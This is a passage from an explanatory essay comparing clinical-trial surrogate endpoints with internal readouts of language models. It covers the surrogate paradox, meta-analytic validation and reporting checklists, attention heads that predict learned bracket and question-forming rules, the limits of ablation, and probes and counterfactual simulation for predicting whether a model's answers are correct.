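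Model developers can run a model on the same prompt with and without a treatment and record both readouts and both answers, which no doctor can do with a patient. Because of random sampling, a model may answer the same prompt differently on two runs, but repeated runs can average out this noise.

Even with perfect data, causal necessity may be the wrong thing to check. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reports that Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim constructed an example of a surrogate that robustly predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome but is not a principal surrogate, and another of a principal surrogate that is useless as a predictor.

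A treatment may act on a hidden state that drives both the surrogate and the outcome. If the surrogate is a noisy measure of that state, it will not change in some patients whose outcome improves. This violates causal necessity, even though the average effects on the surrogate and the outcome go together in every trial. Conversely, if a treatment changes the surrogate in every patient, no patient has *S*(0) = *S*(1), so the surrogate satisfies causal necessity whatever happens to the outcome.

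*Commentary on "Principal Stratification"*, a reply to Pearl about HIV vaccine trials, concedes that measures like Gilbert and Hudgens's are not of ultimate scientific interest, because they evaluate a surrogate only within the setting of one trial. But it defends them as a way to choose which immune markers to use in early vaccine trials.

### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. The paper showed that this can happen under any of the main definitions of a surrogate then in use, including that of a *strong surrogate*, through which the treatment's entire effect on the outcome must pass.

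That last result sounds impossible. If the drug acts only through heart rhythm, improves heart rhythm, and better rhythm saves lives, how can it kill people? Yin and colleagues reproduce an invented example of a heart-rhythm drug, with two types of patient whom the investigators cannot tell apart:

| Type of patient | Share of patients | Good rhythm without drug | Good rhythm with drug | Survival if rhythm is poor | Survival if rhythm is good |
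|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |
| Robust | 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The drug lowers survival from 97.4 to 92.5 percent, even though it raises the share of patients with a good rhythm from 31 to 93 percent. Giving everyone a good rhythm instead of a poor one would raise survival by 30 percentage points, so we would expect the drug to raise it by 0.62 × 0.30, or about 19 points. It doesn't because nearly all the improvement in rhythm occurs in robust patients, who hardly need it, while the drug worsens the rhythm of some fragile patients, who die without a good one.

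The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three sources and proposed a question about each. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recounts these questions as a practical check. One question is whether the treatment might worsen the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the heart-rhythm drugs probably did.

Statisticians also ask whether *confounding*, a shared cause as in the barometer example, might explain why the surrogate is associated with good outcomes. If raising the surrogate does slight harm, a drug that raises it would look beneficial but shorten lives.

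VanderWeele also asks whether the treatment might change the surrogate in one group of people while the outcome depends on the surrogate in another. He calls this a lack of *transitivity*, and the fragile and robust patients are an example. Their hidden type also confounds the relationship between rhythm and survival, so more than one of these problems can occur in a single case. If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", we can be more confident in the surrogate, though the answers are judgments rather than measurements.

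Yin and colleagues offer a condition that investigators can check with data, for a yes-or-no surrogate that carries the whole effect of the treatment. The condition rules out the paradox if a good surrogate value improves the outcome, on average, by more than a threshold. One sufficient threshold is the share of treated patients with a poor surrogate plus the share of controls with both a good surrogate and a good outcome. In the example, this is 7 percent plus 30.2 percent, or 37.2 percent. The benefit of a good rhythm is 30.1 percentage points, which is below the threshold, so the condition correctly fails to rule out the paradox.

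Using this condition requires knowing how much the surrogate affects the outcome. Researchers cannot estimate that effect from correlations in a trial when a hidden factor influences both, but in a language model they can estimate it by intervening on the readout. The other assumption, that a treatment affects behavior only through the readout, will rarely be plausible for a probe or an attention pattern.

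### Comparing effects across many trials

VanderWeele considered the best protection against the paradox to be an approach that Buyse, Molenberghs and others had published in 2000. Instead of asking how a treatment works inside one trial, they collect many randomized trials and look at whether effects on the surrogate have predicted effects on the outcome. For patient *j* in trial *i*, the model is

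$$S_{ij}=\mu_{Si}+\alpha_i Z_{ij}+\varepsilon_{Sij},\qquad Y_{ij}=\mu_{Yi}+\beta_i Z_{ij}+\varepsilon_{Yij}$$

Each trial thus contributes one pair of numbers, its effect on the surrogate (α) and its effect on the outcome (β). The approach separates two kinds of agreement, each measured by an R², the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}}=\frac{\sigma_{SY}^2}{\sigma_{SS}\,\sigma_{YY}},\qquad R^2_{\text{trial}}=\frac{d_{\alpha\beta}^2}{d_{\alpha\alpha}\,d_{\beta\beta}}$$

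The individual-level and trial-level figures cannot be used in place of each other. The individual-level figure uses the variances and covariance of the errors ε to measure how strongly a patient's surrogate and outcome are correlated after adjusting for treatment and trial. The trial-level figure uses the variances and covariance of α and β across trials to measure how strongly the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are correlated. The full version of the trial-level figure also uses each trial's average surrogate value in the control group.

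Statisticians originally needed a different formula for each type of outcome that is not continuous, such as death or relapse. Weir and Taylor describe a later version, based on information theory, that measures how much knowing the surrogate reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It can be interpreted the same way for every type of data.

It's not obvious how high R² has to be. Some agencies use fixed cut-offs, while Weir and Taylor think context must matter too. A more practical guide is the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the outcome. Suppose past trials show that a drug's benefit is about half its effect on the surrogate, and that predictions for a new trial are accurate to within 1.5 points. A drug that improves the surrogate by 2 points has a predicted benefit of 1, but the range runs from −0.5 to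 2.5 and includes harm. The whole range is above zero only if the surrogate improves by more than 3 points, so the threshold is 3. If the two effects are less closely related, the range is wider and the threshold is higher.

Even when the trial-level R² is high, a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome can have opposite signs. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on measures of the chance that this will happen in a new trial, which depends on the size of the effects as well as their correlation. If both effects average zero across trials and their correlation is 0.9 (an R² of 0.81), the signs will differ in about one new trial in seven. If both effects average three standard deviations above zero, the signs will differ in only about 0.3 percent of trials, even with no correlation. A surrogate is therefore most likely to indicate the wrong direction for treatments that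 have little effect.

Bujkiewicz and colleagues test predictions by hiding one trial's outcome effect, predicting it from the surrogate and the other trials, and checking whether the real result falls within the predicted range. They repeat this for every trial. This is a more demanding test than fitting a line to all the trials at once, because the hidden result cannot influence its own prediction.

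The main drawback is the amount of data this approach requires. Deliorman and colleagues call it one of the most general and effective approaches, but note that the necessary trials often don't exist early in a drug's development, when a surrogate would be most useful. Buyse suggests splitting one very large trial into units such as countries. This produces more pairs of effects, but they all come from the same treatment, so they show little about how the surrogate would behave with a different one.

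### A surrogate that passed

Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) has some of the best evidence of any surrogate. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 blood-pressure drug trials with 613,815 participants. The more a treatment lowered blood pressure, the more it reduced major cardiovascular events, strokes, heart failure and deaths from any cause. The evidence for this relationship was strong for the first three outcomes (P < 0.0001) and somewhat weaker for deaths (P = 0.014).

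These P-values show that a relationship exists but not how close it is. Judging that requires the slope, the R² and the range of predictions, which authors should report under the guideline. The reductions in risk also differed between drug classes. All the evidence came from drugs, and Manyara and colleagues caution that it does not establish blood pressure as a surrogate when the treatment is renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidneys.

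The guideline cites a review of cancer trials in which, for 52 percent of surrogates, treatment effects on the surrogate had a correlation of 0.7 or less with treatment effects on overall survival. The correlation reached 0.85 for only 23 percent. A correlation of 0.7 means effects on the surrogate account for about half the variation in effects on survival. Another review found that progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer growing, predicted overall survival better for some treatments, cancer sites and stages than for others.

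### Does the surrogate have to be a cause?

Weir and Taylor adopt a distinction between two families of methods drawn by the statisticians Joffe and Greene. *Causal-effects* methods combine the treatment's effect on the surrogate with the surrogate's effect on the outcome. These methods assume that the surrogate could be changed separately and that it is a cause of the outcome. *Causal-association* methods use only the relationship between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. The treatment must cause both changes, but the surrogate need not cause the outcome.

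The strong surrogate belongs to the causal-effects family, and so does the proportion explained when people read it as the share of the effect that passes through the surrogate. Joffe and Greene also put Prentice's criterion in this family, because people usually read it as a test of whether the whole effect passes through the surrogate. But the criterion's equation only concerns prediction, and the probe that perfectly tracks a hidden state would satisfy it.

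Principal stratification is a causal-association method, even though its criterion is called "causal necessity". The criterion requires that a treatment leave the outcome unchanged in any patient whose surrogate it leaves unchanged, which can be true when the surrogate and the outcome are two effects of a shared cause. The meta-analytic approach requires even less, only that average effects on the surrogate predict average effects on the outcome across trials. A surrogate can therefore pass even if it misses a change in some patients' outcomes.

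A non-causal readout may therefore still be useful for judging treatments. An ablation that leaves behavior unchanged rules out the causal-effects argument for trusting the readout, but it doesn't test how well changes in the readout have predicted changes in behavior across past treatments. An ablation that does change behavior isn't enough to establish trust either, since the adenoma and heart-rhythm examples both involve surrogates that affect the outcome and still mislead.

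Knowing the mechanism still helps when the treatment is new. A purely predictive record covers only treatments like those that produced it, so someone has to argue that the new one is similar enough. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this problem *transportability* and ask when a causal result can be carried over from the population in an experiment to a different one. Their method starts from an explicit account of how the two populations differ. It is hard to tell which differences matter without some idea of why the surrogate and the outcome have moved together.

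Weir and Taylor report that vaccine researchers mostly use causal-effects methods, while cancer researchers mostly use causal-association methods. Vaccines usually work through an immune response that researchers can measure. Cancer researchers can draw on many past trials that recorded both tumor growth and survival.

### What trialists now have to report

Investigators often offer neither kind of argument. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006, 109 of which used a surrogate as the primary outcome. Only 37 of those 109 reports, about a third, discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

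In 2024 the same group surveyed about 200 researchers, clinicians, patients, regulators and others from 30 countries, then published two checklists to improve this. SPIRIT-Surrogate has nine items for a trial's protocol, which is written before the trial starts, and CONSORT-Surrogate has eleven for the final report. Both extend general checklists that trialists already use. Neither requires a particular validation method or a change to a trial's design.

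Under both checklists, authors should state that the primary outcome is a surrogate, name the outcome it stands for, and explain why they used it. They should then present the evidence that it is valid and say whether that evidence comes from the same kind of treatment, disease and patient, or state that there is no such evidence. Manyara and colleagues want evidence at both the individual and the trial level. They give an example that falls short, from a trial that measured reductions in parathyroid hormone. The trial report could cite only observational studies in which patients with very high levels of the hormone had more deaths and fractures.

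The protocol checklist includes an item that the report checklist lacks: authors should list the other surrogates they considered and explain their choice. Manyara and colleagues warn that authors could otherwise pick whichever surrogate suits them. The risk is at least as great for someone studying a language model, who can train a probe at every layer and report only the one whose reading changed.

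Trialists should also say whether they chose the sample size to detect an effect on the surrogate at least as large as the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect that predicts a real benefit. A trial can easily have enough patients to detect a change in the surrogate that is too small to predict a benefit. If the surrogate is one part of a combined outcome, the report should give the result for every part, so readers can see whether the benefit came from the surrogate alone.

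Several items concern what the surrogate leaves out. Authors should comment on whether the trial was large and long enough to reveal harms, and describe any plans to confirm the result on the true outcome. If they collected data on both the surrogate and the true outcome, they should say how other researchers can access them. Sharing these data makes it easier to validate the surrogate in a later meta-analysis.

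The last requirement is to state whether and how investigators told participants, before they enrolled, that the trial would judge the treatment by a surrogate. The group could not find a published example to include in its guidance, so it wrote one.

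## Attention patterns that predict a rule they do not carry out

The statisticians' disagreement over whether a surrogate must be a cause has a parallel in research on attention. An attention pattern may predict what a model will do even if it fails to explain the model's output. Attention patterns are easy to draw as heat maps over the words of a text, and early researchers often read these maps as explanations.

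### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, then combines what it has read using one layer of attention. One network gave a film review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative, with heavy attention on the word "waste". Holding the rest of the network fixed, Jain and Wallace found different attention weights that favored the word "was" but gave the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. The average rank correlation between a word's attention and the effect of deleting that word ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across their datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement.

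Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set individual attention weights to zero in text classifiers. In 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither zeroing the largest weight nor zeroing a random one changed the decision. They suspected this was partly because a text about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. When only one of the two changes altered the decision, it was usually zeroing the largest weight, so they called attention a noisy predictor of importance.

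Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They therefore trained whole models to copy the original predictions while using different attention weights. The models did this, although their weights could not move as far from the originals as in the earlier experiment. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 (on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the substitute weights. The original weights therefore held information about which words mattered, even though a network could reach the same answers with different weights.

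Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a *faithful* one, which describes how the model reached its output. Researchers still disagree about whether attention can be faithful. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against it is mistaken, and that a part of the attention matrix, which they call efficient attention, has a causal role in tasks that depend on context.

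Li and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether attention on familiar inputs predicts how a model will treat unfamiliar ones.

### Two rules that agree on the training data

The main experiment uses strings of brackets and two rules for whether a string is valid. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Under the nesting rule, a running total that adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket must end at zero and never fall below it.

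| String | Running total | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | valid | valid | training |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | invalid | invalid | training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | valid | invalid | test only |

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could classify them perfectly with either rule. Li and colleagues then tested each model on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule, to find out which rule it had learned. A model that follows the nesting rule rejects all of these strings, and one that follows the counting rule accepts them all.

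They trained 270 transformers, varying the number of layers (one to three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four), and the strength of weight decay, which discourages large weights. Each combination of settings had 15 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. The largest models had about 150,000 parameters, and all 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings.

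On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly. Another 28 rejected at least 90 percent of the strings, but only three rejected every one. Eighteen one-layer models classified the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. Changing only the starting weights or the data order could shift a model's accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points. Accuracy on familiar data was therefore almost no help in predicting how a model would classify unfamiliar strings, which is when a developer would want an internal signal.

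### Heads that give the rule away

Each model gives its verdict at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined how each head distributes attention from that marker. They call a bracket a *violation* if the running total is below zero at that point. In `())(`, only the third bracket is a violation. A head counts as *hierarchical* if its attention separates violations from other brackets in at least 80 percent of strings that contain both.

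Most of these heads belong to one of two types. A *violation-detecting* head always gives violations more weight. A *sign-matching* head favors violations if the last bracket is a violation, and favors the other brackets if it is not. Both types favor the last two brackets of `()))`. On `())(`, a violation-detecting head favors the third bracket, while a sign-matching head favors the other three. Among models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81 percent had only sign-matching heads, 9 percent had only violation-detecting heads, 8 percent had both, and 2 percent had neither.

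One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Only 68 percent of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so checking for one would miss many of them. The 96 percent also overstates how well the heads predict the nesting rule, because two-layer models tended toward that rule anyway.

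Li and colleagues also tested predictions on models they had held out. They compared the presence of a hierarchical head with a classifier trained on five simple attention statistics, such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, and with a prediction from the training settings alone. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Predictor | Held-out models with familiar settings | Held-out models with unfamiliar settings |
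|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already trained many models with the same settings can predict the rule better without looking inside the model. The one-layer models also make the 0.85 easier to reach, because they never have the head and never follow the nesting rule. With new settings, the attention signal is useful and fairly good, but far from reliable. It can be used without knowing the test strings, and a crude summary of attention works about as well as a head type defined from the rule.

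### Flattening the attention

To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head's attention uniform across all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the unfamiliar strings fell in models with violation-detecting heads and rose in models with sign-matching heads. The same happened when they replaced each pattern with its average or changed one head at a time.

A model can apply the nesting rule without any particular attention pattern. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that two layers with uniform attention can solve a related bracket task. They also trained models that did so with more than 99 percent accuracy. For the nesting rule, the first layer could average +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing bracket so far. The average is negative exactly when the running total is negative,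 so the model can mark each position with a negative average as a violation. The second layer then averages the marks, and any result above zero means the string is invalid.

Wen and colleagues also trained 40 models that differed only in their starting weights and compared their attention on the same string. By their measure, the patterns differed by 2.20 on average, while random patterns differed by 2.85. All the models reached at least 97 percent accuracy on the task, so solving it constrained the attention pattern only weakly.

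Sign-matching heads predict the nesting rule, but the model can apply it without them. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. If they are side effects, they resemble the barometer. A model has to represent which brackets are violations to apply the nesting rule, and a head can pick up that information without helping to produce the verdict. Such a head could also do harm, because on `())(` it puts most of its weight on the three harmless brackets, whereas uniform attention would weight all four brackets equally.

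When Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behavior on unfamiliar strings, flattening raised accuracy for one group and lowered it for the other. When they classified heads by familiar strings, as they did for the predictions above, flattening tended to lower accuracy for both types. One likely reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on unfamiliar ones. Heads classified on unfamiliar strings predict the nesting rule with 94 percent precision, but a developer with only familiar data could not identify the heads that hinder the rule.

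Even so, for models with sign-matching heads on the unfamiliar strings, flattening usually does not make the model follow the nesting rule less, although its effect on the pattern suggests it would.

### Question-forming models

Li and colleagues repeated the study on 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. The training sentences were like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because in these sentences they are the same word.

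The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main one produces the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" In at least 80 percent of familiar sentences, the relevant heads put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary just before the model begins its question.

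Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The reported precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply that 45 of those 59 models mostly applied the main-clause rule to unfamiliar sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 models without the head. That is a useful difference, but someone who relied on the head would misjudge 22 of the 79 models.

Disabling the heads barely changed accuracy. On unfamiliar sentences, accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points when Li and colleagues replaced the heads' attention with its average and fell by 0.7 points when they flattened it. Neither change was statistically significant, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The pattern therefore predicted the rule without any detectable effect on it, whereas in the bracket models some patterns worked against the rule. Li and colleagues present the bracket result as proof that this can happen and do not claim that it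 is common.

In much larger models, too, a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to what it contributes. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Many heads attend mainly to the lone B, which is also where people tend to look. Removing 800 of these heads, about 16 percent of the total, from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 percent, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50 percent. Removing just 125 heads chosen by their measured effect on the answer pushed accuracy below chance.

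### Why a null ablation is weak evidence

The heads in the question-forming models may still do something, because tests on familiar inputs can miss effects that appear on unfamiliar ones. In the bracket models, flattening all attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The effects on the two kinds of string had a correlation of just 0.24.

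Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but are less reliable on unfamiliar ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) provides direct evidence of backups in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. The model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case Mary. Removing the heads that normally copy the name leaves most of the model's preference for the right answer intact, because other heads become more active. This response gets stronger as more of the main heads are removed. Holding eight of the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model prevents much of the compensation, and the preference drops. Someone who removed only the main heads would therefore greatly underestimate their normal contribution.

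Measuring only accuracy can also hide an ablation's effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on a copying task, where it scores 99.5 percent, and on arithmetic, where it scores zero. Accuracy on arithmetic cannot fall below zero, and on the copying task a model can become much less confident and still give the right answer, so Huang measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on familiar strings, where every model was close to 100 percent, so a drop of 0.6 percent could hide a larger loss of confidence.

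An ablation can also fail to remove the intended head. In GPT-2, the output projection mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so a researcher has to set a head's output to zero before this step to remove it. Huang found existing code that set values to zero after the projection, which deletes a slice of the mixture instead.

For example, suppose two heads output 1 and 2, and the projection returns their sum and difference, 3 and −1. Removing the first head before the projection gives 2 and −2. Setting the first result to zero after the projection gives 0 and −1, which doesn't correspond to removing either head.

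In GPT-2 small, the effects measured by the two methods correlated at only 0.057 across the 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The correlation was 0.001 in a smaller model, DistilGPT2. Li and colleagues changed the attention weights, which come before the projection, so this problem does not affect their results.

Positive results need checking as well. When Huang used the correct method, the five heads that mattered most on one set of copying examples also mattered far more than random heads on a fresh set. But removing them also hurt arithmetic, and a larger rerun weakened the evidence for a difference between the tasks (the P-value rose from 0.078 to 0.274), so it was unclear whether they mattered for copying in particular. Removing a component can damage a model generally, and testing a single behavior cannot distinguish this from a specific role.

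### When attention adds nothing to simpler measurements

The case for using a non-causal readout rests on how well it predicts, so it has to be compared with simpler predictors. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) made this comparison for transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. One of them, Geneformer, was trained on 30 million cells and treats each gene as a token. Biologists have used attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

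Kendiukhov tested this with experiments that turned down one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed. In 280 such experiments on one cell line, attention predicted the affected genes with an AUROC of 0.704, well above chance, but plain correlation between the two genes' activity scored 0.703. The variance of a gene's activity from cell to cell scored 0.881, although it contains no information about which gene the experimenters had turned down. Some genes apparently change in response to almost any disturbance, and the attention scores partly reflected this. Without these comparisons, the attention result might have passed as evidence that attention had captured gene regulation.

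Three simple statistics about each gene (average activity, variance and how often it goes undetected) together scored 0.895. Adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004. In a second cell line, attention scored clearly higher than correlation, at 0.747 against 0.658, but it still added almost nothing to the simple statistics, raising their score of 0.942 by only 0.0001.

Kendiukhov also removed up to 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads, choosing those that best matched known regulatory links. This had no significant effect on the prediction score, whereas removing 20 random heads caused a statistically clear but very small drop, from 0.704 to 0.697. Some of the other null results may also be less informative than they appear, because the baseline of 0.704 matches the score for attention at layer 13. If Kendiukhov was measuring that same score, disabling parts of the model after that layer's attention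 could not have changed it.

The comparison with simple statistics is stronger evidence because its result held across two cell lines and several ways of splitting the data. Its main weakness, which Kendiukhov acknowledges, is that there was no known set of regulatory links to show that the method would detect a real signal if attention contained one.

The bracket models also had a simple baseline: their training settings predicted the rule better than attention did, as long as the settings were familiar. Attention was useful only when Li and colleagues held out a whole combination of settings. Kendiukhov ran similarly demanding tests, holding out both the affected genes and the experiments, and attention still added almost nothing.

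### How far the bracket result reaches

Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules before they looked inside any model, and they used the nesting rule to define a hierarchical head. A developer worried about a deployed model usually cannot list the rules it might have learned, let alone say what each would look like in its attention. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting failures to generalize is still a significant challenge for interpretability.

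The link between hierarchical heads and the nesting rule is a correlation across 270 models. Training that many was feasible because each was tiny, but nobody can train hundreds of frontier models to find out which attention patterns go with which behavior. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads and random variation between training runs to matter less in larger models, which would make this kind of study harder to repeat.

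The testing method is easier to apply elsewhere than the heads are. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, proposes judging an interpretation by whether it predicts behavior on new data on which the competing shortcuts fail, such as the unfamiliar bracket strings. Causal signals can do better than non-causal ones on such a test, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which causal features better predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs.

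A hierarchical head is evidence about a model as a whole. It can help someone choose between two models that score equally well on familiar data, but it does not identify which of a model's answers are wrong.

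## Probes that predict whether an answer is correct

To flag individual wrong answers, a monitor needs a signal that varies between answers, so several groups have trained probes to predict whether a particular answer is right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that such predictions should rest on causal signals. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* compares three sources of prediction, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

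### Confidence, ordinary probes and causal features

The simplest signal of correctness is *output confidence*, the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. It requires no training and no access to activations, but it misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

A *correctness probe* is a linear probe trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Researchers choose which layer and token the probe reads, and they usually pick the last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its answer. Huang and colleagues call features chosen this way *causal-agnostic*, because the choice uses no knowledge of how the model solves the task.

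Causal features are parts of the activations that, according to interventions, carry a quantity the task depends on. To find one, a researcher proposes the steps by which the model reaches its answer, then looks for the place where it stores the result of each step. Huang and colleagues use *distributed alignment search*, which takes activations from two prompts, a *base* and a *source*, and replaces only part of the base activation:

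$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})$$

The columns of *R* are perpendicular unit vectors that span a small subspace. The search adjusts *R* until swapping this part changes the model's answer in the way the proposed steps predict. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare the swap to debugging, where a programmer pauses a program, copies in the value a variable had in another run, and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

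### Counterfactual simulation on a price question

One of the tasks consists of questions like "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $3." The proposed solution checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes only if both are true. Huang and colleagues located both checks at the token for the whole-dollar part of the item's price, the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12. They located the checks using only questions the model had answered correctly.

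*Counterfactual simulation* tests whether the model went through the same steps on a new question. Suppose it answers yes when asked whether a $6 item costs between $4 and $9. If it used the two checks, its activations should record that the price passed both. The lower-bound check can be tested as follows:

1. Take a base question the model is known to answer correctly, such as the $3 item above. The model answers no, because $3 passes the upper-bound check but fails the lower-bound one.
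2. Copy the lower-bound part of the activation from the $6 question into the base run, leaving everything else alone.
3. Let the base run finish. It now has two passed checks, so the model should answer yes.
4. Repeat this with other base questions and record how often the model gives the expected answer.

The upper-bound check works the same way, with base questions such as a $12 item in the same range. With *k* base questions, the score for each check is

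$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer after swap}_i=\text{expected answer}_i\big]$$

Using many base questions averages out the peculiarities of each one. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the check in its usual way, so its answer is less likely to be right. The method can also detect when the model answers yes even though its activations record a failed check, because the swap will then leave the base answer at no. But if the model gets a check wrong and clearly records the wrong result, the score will be high and the method will miss the error.

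The expected answer can come from the new question or from the model's answer to it. A monitor has to use the model's answer, because anyone who can work out the checks from the question already knows whether the model is right. A "no" is harder to interpret than a "yes" because either check could have failed. Huang and colleagues also noticed that the model may skip the upper-bound check when the price is below the lower bound.

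### Value probing

Counterfactual simulation is slow because every base question requires another run of the model. *Value probing* avoids this by training a linear classifier on the subspace that the search found. The classifier learns to read the value of the variable, such as whether the price passed the lower-bound check, rather than whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability of the most likely value:

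$$\text{score}=\max_i \, P(V=v_i\mid h)$$

If the classifier gives "passed" a probability of 0.98, the model has probably reached a clear result on the check. If it gives 0.55, the activation lies near the boundary between the two values, and the answer is worth rechecking. Unlike a correctness probe, the classifier can be trained without wrong answers, which is useful when errors are rare or hard to find.

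### Results on familiar and altered questions

Besides the price questions, the model had to name the person mentioned only once in a sentence, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues then altered each task in two ways that left the correct method unchanged but made the model less accurate. The table shows one alteration per task. Each cell gives the AUROC on familiar questions, then on altered ones. The confidence and simulation columns use the best reported variant.

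| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe, last prompt token | Probe, causal location | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency symbol | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.955 → 0.693 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.914 → 0.806 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Cities: different examples in prompt | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.895 → 0.917 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
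| Multiple choice: distracting option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.682 → 0.931 | 0.940 → 0.830 | 0.940 → 0.828 | 0.774 → 0.846 | 0.919 → 0.860 |

On familiar questions, there was little reason to prefer counterfactual simulation, because the ordinary probe at the last prompt token did better on three of the five tasks and took far less computation. On altered questions, counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of 10 settings. Huang and colleagues report that its average gain in AUROC over earlier methods was 13.84 percent. Value probing was much less consistent and often did worse than plain confidence.

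### Did non-causal signals fail, or only these ones?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably indicate its behavior. Their results support the weaker claim that knowing which parts of the model produce its behavior helps a researcher choose which internal signals to monitor.

One reason is that the last prompt token is itself a causal location, since the model produces its answer from there. In the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, it is also where the search found the causal variable, which is why the two probe columns nearly match. In the other three tasks the locations differ, and the probe at the causal location scored higher on all six altered versions, by an average of 0.11. This is the fairest comparison in the study because both columns use the same kind of probe. Counterfactual simulation also uses extra runs and knowledge of the task, so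 its larger advantage can't be credited to the causal features alone.

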